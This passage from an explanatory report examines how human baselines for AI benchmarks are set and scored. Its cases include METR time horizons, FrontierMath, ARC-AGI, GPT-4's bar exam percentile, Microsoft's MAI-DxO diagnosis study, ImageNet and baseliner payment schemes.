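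Knowledge of the project may not explain the whole gap between contractors and maintainers. Some contractors did not know the repository's tools and methods, and a contractor who already knew them might have been much faster. Researchers could separate these two causes by paying contractors to study the repository for a day before the timed work begins.

The AI models in the comparison, all from 2024, did worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Issue 11 required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer under five minutes. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, so it should have solved this issue easily, but it scored zero in all eight attempts. Its average score on the four issues with contractor times was 0.43, roughly what would be expected on tasks that take 70 to 110 minutes.

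This is one reason METR treats its results as comparisons with a low-context worker, meaning someone with the right skills but no knowledge of the particular project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. METR also designs its tasks to need little background, so the gap on them is probably smaller than on the repository issues. A company choosing between an AI agent and a freelancer can use such a baseline directly, but one deciding whether to give an agent the work of its own experienced staff needs times from those staff.

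### The FrontierMath competition

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of 300 mathematics problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate work to research. To get a human baseline, Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2025. About forty people, roughly half outstanding undergraduates and half specialists, competed in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, run at its medium setting, tried the same problems.

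| | Problems solved, of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% |
| All teams combined | 8 | 35% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |

The model beat the average team and lost to the best team and to all the teams combined. The combined score counts a problem as solved if at least one team solved it. AI researchers call this kind of scoring pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then

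pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *p* = 0.19 and *k* = 8, this gives 81 percent. The teams reached only 35 percent because they mostly solved the same problems. On average, more than four teams solved each problem that anyone solved, and nobody solved the other 15. Extra attempts help much less when some problems are too hard for everyone.

The combined score still gives the humans an advantage. As Epoch AI points out, they had up to eight attempts at each problem, while o4-mini had one. The combined score also counts a problem as solved if any team got it right, so nobody had to choose between the teams' answers. If three teams had worked together and reached three different answers, they would have had to pick one and might have picked wrongly.

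On the other hand, the average team's score probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. Sixteen of the 23 problems needed specialist knowledge of topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory, and no team had a specialist in all four. Combining the teams' results fills these gaps but also gives them extra attempts at each problem. Epoch AI therefore placed human performance in the competition between the average and combined scores, at about 20 to 30 percent. More time might also have helped. The limit allowed under 12 minutes per problem, although team members could divide the problems among themselves. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

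Twenty-three problems are also very few. Let *p* now be the share of problems like these that o4-mini would solve in the long run. The values of *p* that are compatible with 5 successes in 23, at the usual 95 percent level, are those that satisfy

|5/23 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/23)

The solution runs from about 10 to 42 percent, a range that includes every human score in the table. Comparing the results problem by problem doesn't help much. The combined teams solved every problem that o4-mini solved, plus three more. If the two sides were equally good, all three differences would favor the same side a quarter of the time.

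Epoch AI also estimated what people would score on the full benchmark, which has a larger share of easier problems. It calculated a score for each of three difficulty levels and weighted the scores to match the full set. This raised the average team to about 30 percent and the combined teams to about 52 percent. But the competition had only three problems from the middle level, which makes up 40 percent of the benchmark, so each of them counted for more than 13 percentage points of the estimate.

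Epoch AI doubted the method because the same weighting gave o4-mini about 37 percent, when its actual score on the full benchmark was 19 percent. If the human figures are too high by the same proportion, the human range would be about 15 to 27 percent.

In 2025 Epoch AI expected models to be clearly above 30 to 50 percent by the end of the year. In December OpenAI reported 40.3 percent for GPT-5.2, within that range. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so today's best models are very probably above the range, and whether they are ahead of humans no longer depends on which human score is used.

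### What "solvable by humans" means

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consist of puzzles that require no specialist knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". How easy they are for humans depends heavily on how one combines their scores.

In the original version of ARC-AGI, from 2019, people work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the human results. Two people tried the 100 private tasks and scored 97 and 98 percent, and between them they solved every task. A separate study assigned ten crowdworkers to each public evaluation task. They averaged 64 percent, but 99 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one person.

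ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. Its leaderboard listed a human panel at 100 percent. Nine or ten people typically tried each task, and the score meant that at least two of them had solved at least part of it, not that any one person had scored 100 percent. The LessWrong post estimates from a chart in the benchmark's technical report that the average participant solved at most 53 percent of the tasks used to rank AI systems. Other published averages, of 60 and 75 percent, seem to cover different sets of tasks.

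GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, about level with the average participant but 47 points below the panel's 100 percent. The post also predicted that no system would ever score above 95 percent. In November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent, far above the average participant but still below the panel.

The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with 135 short games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. Nearly 500 members of the public tested candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve 100 percent of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

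The 100 percent again results from the selection rule. About ten people tried each game, and the makers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. People completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another. The private games are harder, so their completion rate is probably lower.

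Part of the shortfall may be due to people giving up early, since half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes. But a rule that requires two successes also lets in some games that few people can complete. If a share *p* of the public can complete a game and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> − 10*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>9</sup>

A game that only one person in ten can complete has a 26 percent chance of passing, and one that two in ten can complete has a 62 percent chance. The rule is a sensible way to show that some people can complete a game without training, but it doesn't show that most people can.

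ARC-AGI-3 scores AI systems by comparing the number of actions they take with the number taken by people. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, up to a cap. At first, *h* was the number of actions taken by the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize found that one lucky early choice could set a standard that was hard to match, and it switched to the median player in April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*.

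If the second-best player took 20 actions and both the median player and the system took 30, the system would score 44 percent under the old rule and 100 percent under the new one. In practice, the change added only about half a percentage point because AI scores were so low at the time.

The median covers only players who completed the level, so a score of 100 percent does not represent the average participant. Unfinished levels score zero and later levels count for more, so someone who completes only three levels of a five-level game cannot score above 40 percent, however few actions they take.

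AI systems have since passed this baseline too. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. It scored 99.9 percent overall with software that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves, and 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own notes. GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent in November. These results put the best systems ahead of a typical successful newcomer, and therefore ahead of the average participant. The score doesn't measure whether they beat the best newcomer on every level.

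### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score of 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination, the licensing test for lawyers in most American states, and said this was around the top 10 percent of test-takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that this ranking matched results from February sittings in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than test-takers in general.

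Martínez kept GPT-4's score the same and estimated its percentile in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

If a system passed the test, comparing it only with people who also passed lowers its percentile, because everyone removed from the comparison scored below it. If *P* is the share of all test-takers the system outscores and *f* is the share who fail, its percentile among those who pass is (*P* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). The 62nd and 48th percentiles are consistent if about 27 percent of first-time test-takers fail, which is a believable rate.

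First-time test-takers are a fair comparison for a claim about law graduates, and people who passed are a better one for a claim about new lawyers. Neither group is a good guide to how lawyers with ten years of practice would score, since they may have forgotten much of what the exam covers. Martínez also questioned how OpenAI had graded the essays, so the score of 298 may be too high. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but it is still easy to choose the wrong comparison group, because published percentiles usually describe whoever took the test.

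### Average, top tenth, best person or team

An average score suits claims about typical workers, as long as the people tested are a reasonable sample of those workers. It can hide a split between people who find the tasks easy and people who can't do them, so researchers should also look at the spread of scores. The median is safer when a few people score very low because they misunderstood the task.

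For claims about strong experts, the top tenth of participants is usually a better baseline than the single best person, because it depends less on luck and on the number of people tested. Researchers need to specify whether they mean the cutoff score for the top tenth or the average score within it. If scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the cutoff is about 73 and the average within the top tenth is about 78. Using the top tenth also requires a fairly large sample, since the cutoff's margin of error is about plus or minus 3 points with 100 people and 7 points with 24.

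The best individual score rises as researchers test more people. With the same distribution, the best score would average about 68 in groups of three, about 75 in groups of ten and about 85 in groups of a hundred. Roughly three people attempted each *TasteVal* task.

Researchers who have no contest winner and use the top scorer in their own sample instead should test that person or team again on new tasks, because the top score may partly reflect luck. In the FrontierMath competition, the best of the eight teams solved six problems. If all the teams had been equally good, with the same chance of solving each of the eight problems that anyone solved, we would still expect the luckiest team to solve about six.

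If the claim requires a team score, the members should work together and submit one answer, as they did within each FrontierMath team. Combining the answers of people who worked separately is a good way to check that a task is possible. To use the combined score as a standard for AI, researchers should give the model the same number of attempts, or have both the people and the model choose a single final answer without knowing which answer is right.

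## Tools, instructions, practice and test format

The same people can score very differently depending on what they are allowed to look up, how well they understand the task and how much they have practised. A later version of Microsoft's 2025 study comparing an AI system with doctors measured how much one of these conditions mattered.

### Doctors without reference works

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file answers each request. A second model judges whether the diagnosis is close enough to the correct one that the patient's treatment would be largely the same.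 Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as arguing against the leading diagnosis.

The 21 doctors practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They tried only the 56 most recent cases, and the best doctor got 41 percent right, about twice the average. MAI-DxO scored 80 percent with a limited budget for tests and 85.5 percent in its most expensive setting, and it did about as well on the 56 cases as on all 304. With the limited budget, its tests cost $2,396 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors, so its lead in that setting didn't depend on spending more on tests.

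Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using search engines or any other outside source for two reasons. The cases are online, so a search might have turned up the answer, and some search engines show AI-generated summaries that could contain hints. The researchers also wanted to measure the doctors' own diagnostic ability rather than indirectly measure that of AI tools the doctors might consult.

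The first reason justifies keeping doctors away from the published cases, but not from textbooks. The researchers could have supplied an offline medical library, or blocked the journal's website and checked the search logs. The second reason is sound if the claim is about what doctors can do from memory. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of medical writing, so a ban on looking things up handicaps it much less than it handicaps a doctor.

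Nori and colleagues acknowledged that doctors don't normally work under this restriction, and they asked whether the right comparison is one doctor or a whole hospital team. None of the patients in the test was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test could not measure how often MAI-DxO would raise a false alarm. Margondai and colleagues add that Microsoft was evaluating its own system. The doctors may also have rushed. Although they had no time limit, the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

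The journal *Science* published a new version of the study in October 2026, and this time it included doctors with references. The results appear in 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, an article on the South Korean news site iNews24:

| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Generalists without references | 22% |
| Doctors with textbooks and web search | 36% |
| MAI-DxO | 83% |

If the doctors in the two rows were equally able, references reduced the system's lead from 61 points to 47, so the restriction accounted for a little under a quarter of the gap. The restriction also affected news coverage. The iNews24 article called the system 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, which is the comparison without references. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) said "more than twice as accurate", which fits the comparison with references.

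Much of the remaining gap may come from the choice of cases and doctors. The technology site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams handle such difficult cases in real hospitals. The system scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent on data from American emergency admissions.

Some researchers still test doctors without references. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of primary care, doctors questioned a simulated patient by text and had no other source of information. They had to propose a diagnosis and a treatment or medication plan. Doctors often look up drugs and doses before prescribing, so the study measures memory more than ordinary practice, especially for the treatment plan.

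### The dispute over nested sentences

Missing instructions can put the machine at a disadvantage instead. The clearest case is an argument about grammar, in which people at first seemed to do better than language models. The test used sentences like this one, adapted from the examples in the research:

*The doctors that the cyclist by the trees visits are old.*

This sentence has one clause inside another. The doctors are old, and the cyclist visits them. The model gets the sentence only up to "trees" and must choose between "visits" and "visit". "Visits" is correct because there is one cyclist, but the plural nouns on either side of "cyclist" make "visit" an easy mistake. This pattern, a singular noun between two plural ones, was the hardest.

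Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested eight language models in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022). The models were nearly perfect when little separated the inner noun from its verb. When a phrase such as "by the trees" came between them, the models chose the wrong verb more than half the time on the hardest pattern, which is worse than chance. People in an earlier experiment had done better, so the models seemed to lack a basic human ability.

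Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, noticed that researchers had tested people and language models under very different conditions. The people received instructions, 40 practice trials, and feedback after every answer, even during the test. The models were given only the beginning of each sentence, with no instructions or examples.

Lampinen therefore put a few correct sentences in front of each question as examples. These used different words from the test sentences and were mostly simpler. Without examples, the main model, a 2022 large language model called Chinchilla, too did worse than chance on two of the hard patterns. With two short examples it made fewer errors than people on every pattern, and with eight its error rate was below 10 percent on all of them. A model a tenth of the size also beat the human scores. When Lampinen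 nested the test sentences one level deeper, Chinchilla made more errors, but still fewer than people had made on the hardest of the original sentences.

Two examples are too few to teach a model grammar. Lampinen explains that a model trained to continue any text from the internet has learned to continue careless forum posts and jokes as well as correct prose. The examples indicate which kind of text should follow, which a bare fragment does not. There is good evidence for this, because eight examples with several nouns and verbs but no nesting still brought the error rate far below the human one. Adding nested examples helped somewhat more, so the model may also have benefited from something like practice.

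Lampinen then reanalyzed the human data and found that people were not clearly better than chance the first time they saw the hardest patterns after their practice block. Their errors on the pattern in the example seemed to fall as they saw it more often, but only 55 people finished the experiment and each saw it five times, so the improvement could be due to chance (*p* = 0.063). If the improvement is real, the human score comes from people who were still learning during the test.

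Even the new comparison was far from exact. The people were tested in Italian, while the models were tested in English. People also had to spot a grammatical error and could wait until the end of the sentence, whereas the models had to choose a verb at once. We therefore can't tell from the results how much better Chinchilla was than people, but they do show that the earlier failures were poor evidence that such models cannot handle nested sentences. Developers now train most models to follow instructions, which makes this failure less likely.

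### ImageNet and the 5.1 percent

For years, the best-known human score in AI came mostly from one person. The score was for an annual competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The competition used 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Each photograph had one official label, and a program was marked right if any of its five guesses matched that label.

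In 2014 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, trained himself to do the task. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compares his results, and those of a second person, with GoogLeNet, the program that won that year:

| | Practice images | Test images | Human error | GoogLeNet's error on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
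| Second person | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet lost to Karpathy, one of the two people tested, and easily beat the other. Karpathy had practised five times as much, which probably explains part of the difference, though with only two people we can't separate practice from talent. The organisers concluded that people need a significant amount of training to compete with the programs at all.

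Early in 2015, researchers at Microsoft reported an error of 4.94 percent and announced that they had surpassed human-level performance. The human figure is too imprecise to support this. With 1,500 images, its 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points either way, roughly seven times the program's lead. That margin covers only the choice of images. It says nothing about how another person with the same practice would have done. "Superhuman" meant a slightly lower error than one student had achieved on a sample.

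ImageNet's labels were a separate problem. A photograph of a desk with a computer on it might be officially labelled "desk", although "monitor" would be just as correct. According to *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Shankar and colleagues relabelled 20,000 ImageNet images and found that about 20 percent had more than one valid label.

Having more than one valid label for an image matters less when people have five guesses, because they can often name everything in the picture, but it matters a lot when only the first guess counts, as became usual later. Suppose 20 percent of images have two valid labels, and a person always recognises both but has to pick one at random. The person scores 90 percent without making a real mistake. A program trained on images from the same source may learn which label the dataset's makers tended to choose. If it picks the official label three times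 out of four, it scores 95 percent without recognising the objects any better.

For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five people judged each proposed label. The paper kept 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, removed 3,163 images that had no acceptable label, and accepted any valid label as a right answer. Shankar and colleagues used a similar principle for a new human baseline in 2020. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which follows their scoring, leaves out problematic images and accepts a first guess if reviewers marked it as correct or unclear. It then averages the categories' accuracies, so each category has equal weight.

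Shankar and colleagues trained five people and tested them on all 1,000 categories. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the object categories, which exclude living things, people were still about 4 percentage points more accurate than the best model. If "superhuman" means beating the best of five trained people at naming something that is really in the picture, the 2015 announcement came about five years too early. The re-test changed the people, their training and the labels at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

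Correcting labels can raise models' scores too. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a later check of strong models, which found that nearly half of their apparent errors were valid alternative labels. Yet even for the most advanced models, human reviewers could readily recognize about 40 percent of the errors as real mistakes. Researchers who find bad labels in a benchmark therefore need to rescore both humans and models, since they can't assume which will gain.

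### When identical conditions are unfair

Giving people and models exactly the same material is sometimes unfair. A sentence fragment with no explanation is an odd test for either, and Lampinen compares it with shouting a question at a stranger in the street. People who come to a laboratory know, even before they read the instructions, that they are in an experiment and should try to answer correctly. A model may need examples to put it in a comparable position.

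Firestone's suggestion of giving each side a version of the task that suits it applies here, within limits. Support is fair if it removes an obstacle unrelated to the claim, but not if it supplies part of the ability the claim is about. For example, showing people sample pictures of each dog breed is reasonable if the claim is about recognising what is in a photograph, since the programs learned from hundreds of labelled pictures of each breed. But if the claim is about how many breeds people already know, the sample pictures give away the answers.

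Giving people a shortlist of answers can easily change a task. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls it infeasible for untrained people to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, so its researchers first narrowed them to a few likely labels for each image. This is a good way to collect labels, but in a human baseline, a shortlist of five raises the chance of a lucky guess from one in a thousand to one in five and rules out most possible mistakes. If people get the shortlist, the model should choose from it too.

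AI models also do better in some interfaces than in others. In *AppSci-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 11.9 percent in a common set of agent software and 33.3 percent in OpenAI's own coding tool. Claude Opus 5 gained much less from Anthropic's own tool, rising from 55.7 to 59.1 percent. The companies' tools did not keep to the same budget and used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write), so some of the gain may come from extra work. But the common software also made models code through a bare command line, which may not have suited them. If a human baseline had fallen between GPT-5.5's two scores, the choice of software would have determined whether the model beat it.

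A developer has much more incentive to find the best interface for its own system than to find the best one for people. Lampinen advises matching the effort spent on each. Researchers who improved the human instructions through several pilots may need to refine the model's prompt as well. It is at least as important to improve the human setup when the model's prompt has been refined. If a team tries thirty prompts on the model and gives doctors the first version of a chat window, some of the model's lead may come from the extra prompt testing.

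### Setting the conditions

Baseliners should start by practising on unscored tasks of the same kind as the real ones, learning the right answers to them and getting used to the software. For a best-effort baseline, practice should continue until a pilot group stops improving, which may take days if people have to learn hundreds of categories. For a routine baseline, people who already do the job need only enough practice to stop struggling with the interface. If the claim is about complete newcomers, such as the players in ARC-AGI-3, they should get no practice on the task itself. The model's prompt can include the same practice tasks and answers as examples.

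Researchers can check whether people had enough practice by comparing their scores on early and late tasks. If each person gets the tasks in a random order, the early and late ones should be equally hard on average. If baseliners then score 50 percent on the first quarter of their tasks and 62 percent on the last, they were probably still learning, and their overall average understates what they could do with more practice. Nori and colleagues randomised the order of cases for each doctor, which makes this check possible. The researchers also didn't tell the doctors whether their diagnoses were right, so the doctors could get used to the chat window but had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

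Human baseliners and the model need the same information about the task, though not always in the same form. The easiest way to do this is to list everything either side will receive, including instructions, examples, the scoring rule and any feedback, and check the list for gaps. The scoring rule is easy to forget. In the Microsoft study, a diagnosis that named the right general type of disease but the wrong cause counted as a failure. A doctor who doesn't know this might stop at an answer that would justify calling a specialist. In the 2026 primary-care study, the simulated patient answered only the first one or two questions when a message contained several unrelated ones. Both the baseliner and the model need to know this before sending a long list of questions.

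The interface should let people work roughly as they would for the same purpose elsewhere, as the pathologists did with glass slides and microscopes. It doesn't have to be elaborate. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that a well-designed page was enough for people without special expertise to check ImageNet labels well. They chose the existing label, one alternative, both or neither.

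If the AI and the humans use different formats, researchers should test whether the difference matters. MAI-DxO could ask several questions or order several tests at once, but the doctors made one request at a time. Nori and colleagues reran the system with the doctors' restriction on the 56 cases, and it scored 83.9 percent both ways. So the extra freedom does not explain the system's accuracy. Making several requests at once might still have helped the doctors, who could have found it tedious to type each one separately. The researchers would have had to let some doctors do this to find out.

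Researchers also need a rule on AI assistance before recruiting. "No chatbots" is too vague, since web searches now return AI-written summaries and many programming tools suggest code. If the baseline is meant to represent people without AI, baseliners should have a browser and software with those features switched off, and researchers should record which tools the baseliners use. A written ban won't prevent all undisclosed chatbot use by paid participants.

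For a routine baseline, people should have whatever AI assistants they normally use at work. The researchers should record each assistant's name and version, because next year's assistant may produce a very different human score. They should also test the assistant alone on the same tasks. If analysts with an assistant solve 70 percent of the tasks and the assistant alone solves 68 percent, the human baseline mostly measures the assistant.

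## Payment, effort and failed attempts

Even people with the right tools, clear instructions and enough practice may not try very hard. Researchers pay baseliners partly to prevent this, but a badly designed payment scheme can encourage people to hurry or give up. Researchers must also decide how to treat failed attempts, and this choice can change the baseline considerably.

### Does pay raise scores?

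*Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (2011) gives a much-cited estimate of the effect of pay. The psychologist Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined experiments, with 2,008 participants in total, that randomly offered some people rewards for doing well on intelligence tests. Rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. According to Penn Today's *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (2011), motivation accounted for almost 15 points among people with below-average scores and about four among the rest. If these estimates were right, a human baseline from unpaid volunteers could be far too low.

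The estimate was much too high. It included a 1978 paper by Stephen Breuning, a child psychologist whom a US government report later found to have fabricated results in other work. Breuning had reported that rewards such as record albums and portable radios raised IQ scores. After that paper was retracted in December 2024, Duckworth and colleagues reran their analysis without it. The effect shrank but was still statistically significant, according to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025). However, all four of their tests now showed strong evidence of publication bias, which usually means that experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. Correcting for this bias reduced the estimate to 0.16 standard deviations, or 2 to 3 IQ points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The team retracted the article in May 2025.

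*Is trying harder enough?* reports two newer experiments, with 500 and 1,237 adults recruited online. Everyone took a three-minute test of mental paper folding. The researchers then offered a random half £2 if they beat their first score on a second version of the test. These people said beforehand that they would try harder, but neither experiment found that the extra effort significantly raised scores. *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort*, based on an experiment with 99 adults, also found that pay raised effort but not scores.

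*Is trying harder enough?* concludes that effort has little or no effect on such scores, but its data are too imprecise to show this. In the larger experiment, one standard deviation of extra effort raised scores by an estimated 0.27 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.62, which is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) offered pupils at two American and four Shanghai high schools money to try hard on a test. The American pupils did substantially better when offered money, but the Shanghai pupils did not. Paid or not, the Shanghai pupils still got almost twice as many questions right as the paid Americans, according to The Hechinger Report.

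The simplest explanation for these mixed results is that money helps mainly people who were not already trying. The Shanghai pupils were probably already trying, and so were many of the online participants, whose future work depends partly on their record. Low effort is most likely to distort a baseline when participants have nothing at stake, as with students who take part for course credit.

Three-minute tests are also weak evidence about tasks that last all day. Someone working on a program for eight hours has to keep going after several ideas have failed, and pay may affect persistence more than it affects concentration during a short test. *Is trying harder enough?* accepts that effort matters in tasks that depend on persistence.

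Asking people after a test how hard they tried is a poor way to measure their effort. In a study of 393 people in the same paper, the effort they reported afterwards correlated with their scores at 0.24, but the effort they had promised beforehand correlated at only 0.03. People who think they did well probably conclude that they tried hard.

### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

Paying for correct answers also gives people a reason to cheat, and chatbots have made cheating easy. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, two websites where people do small jobs for money. They accepted only participants in the United States with an approval rating above 98 percent. Their detection methods flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific as using AI, compared with 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Twenty of the Mechanical Turk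 participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

The samples are small, and people may behave differently on a benchmark than in a survey, but a difference this large could ruin a human baseline. Suppose people working alone score 60 percent on a benchmark and a chatbot scores 95. The "human" average will be about 63 percent if 8 percent of participants secretly copy the chatbot's answers, and about 89 percent if 84 percent do. An AI model that scored 80 percent would be well above the first average but below the second, even though it is much better than people working alone.

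Screening participants by approval rating evidently doesn't keep out those who use chatbots. Researchers can supervise participants in person or record their screens, which costs more but is affordable when there are only a few hundred attempts and each takes hours.

### METR's bonuses

HCAST is a set of software tasks that supplies most of the longer tasks in METR's time-horizon estimates. METR recorded baseliners' screens and audio and excluded attempts in which they had used forbidden AI tools. Baseliners earned bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than others.

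METR needed successes because it defines a task's length by how long successful people take. If *n* people succeed, in times *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>n</sub>, the length is the geometric mean of their times:

*L* = (*t*<sub>1</sub> × *t*<sub>2</sub> × … × *t*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

A few very slow attempts affect this less than they would an ordinary average. It also predicts better which tasks AI models will solve.

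The payment scheme had a side effect. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early, so that they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. To see why, suppose a baseliner is stuck on a hard task and thinks that six more hours would give a 30 percent chance of a $600 bonus. That is worth $30 an hour. If another task offers an 80 percent chance of $150 for two hours' work, it is worth $60 an hour, and the baseliner should switch. (These sums are invented.)

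METR ended up with 286 successful attempts out of about 460. The rest included both failures and attempts it had excluded for other reasons, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. On the longer tasks, the success rate was often below half.

The time horizon of human baseliners, like that of an AI model, is the task length at which they succeed half the time. METR paid its baseliners for up to eight hours per task, so their horizon should have been about eight hours, but it was only about 1.5 hours. Taken literally, this means that OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals in 2025.

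METR doesn't take the figure literally. It believes many baseliners failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some lacked the expertise for a particular task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. METR therefore leaves failed attempts out when it calculates task lengths. It also does so because measuring, for each task, how the chance of success rises with time would have required many more attempts.

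These are good reasons to distrust the 1.5-hour figure, but it is hard to say which failures should count. Giving up out of boredom is weak evidence that a task is difficult, whereas a lack of expertise is a real limit on what a person can do. Models also give up. METR examined 32 failed attempts by OpenAI's o1 and found that the model had abandoned the task too early in 16, which still counted as failures.

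Failed human attempts can make AI look better or worse, depending on how researchers use them. Counting them in a human success rate lowers that rate, which makes AI look better by comparison. Ignoring them when measuring task length makes hard tasks seem shorter than they are, so a model that solves those tasks gets too little credit. METR leaves them out of its task lengths, which tends to understate models' time horizons.

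### How much the conventions matter

In January 2026 METR published a note by one of the paper's main authors, who estimated that different conventions for human times could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would add about 25 percent to the average task length. Treating a failed attempt of several hours as evidence that the task takes even longer would raise the average further. Hiring the best engineers would lower it, because they work faster.

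In a second note, published in March, METR examined how noisy the human times are. About 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length. Because of this noise, the tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than they look, since overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, although METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent. Excluding failed attempts biases the horizons in the opposite direction, but nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out.

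Some tasks have no usable human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR relied on an expert's value for 29 percent of its 228 tasks, either because it had no human times or because it considered them invalid, for instance after too few successes. Payment may have distorted some of these values too. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that no baseliner completed. METR's main evidence for its length was the number of hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more the higher that number was. The contributor says they reported honestly, but objects that the arrangement rewarded exaggeration. *ABC-Bench*'s payment terms avoided this problem.

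The contributor then reran METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, and the trend hardly changed. These choices affect the estimated rate of progress less than they affect any one model's horizon, because METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours and a 25 percent error is small by comparison. Individual horizons are very uncertain anyway. METR's January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

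### Comparing models with human reliability

People's success rate is not 50% at every task length, so a model's 50% time horizon does not directly show whether the model is better than people. An independent re-analysis of METR's data in early 2026 therefore proposed a human-relative horizon, the task length up to which a model succeeds more often than METR's baseliners.

METR describes the chance of success on a task that takes *t* minutes with a logistic curve:

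*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* − *b* log<sub>2</sub> *t*)</sup>)

The intercept *a* sets the success rate on one-minute tasks, and the slope *b* sets how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. Let *a*<sub>M</sub> and *b*<sub>M</sub> be the model's values and *a*<sub>H</sub> and *b*<sub>H</sub> the human ones. The two success rates are equal when

*a*<sub>M</sub> − *b*<sub>M</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *t* = *a*<sub>H</sub> − *b*<sub>H</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *t*

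Solving for *t* gives the crossing point:

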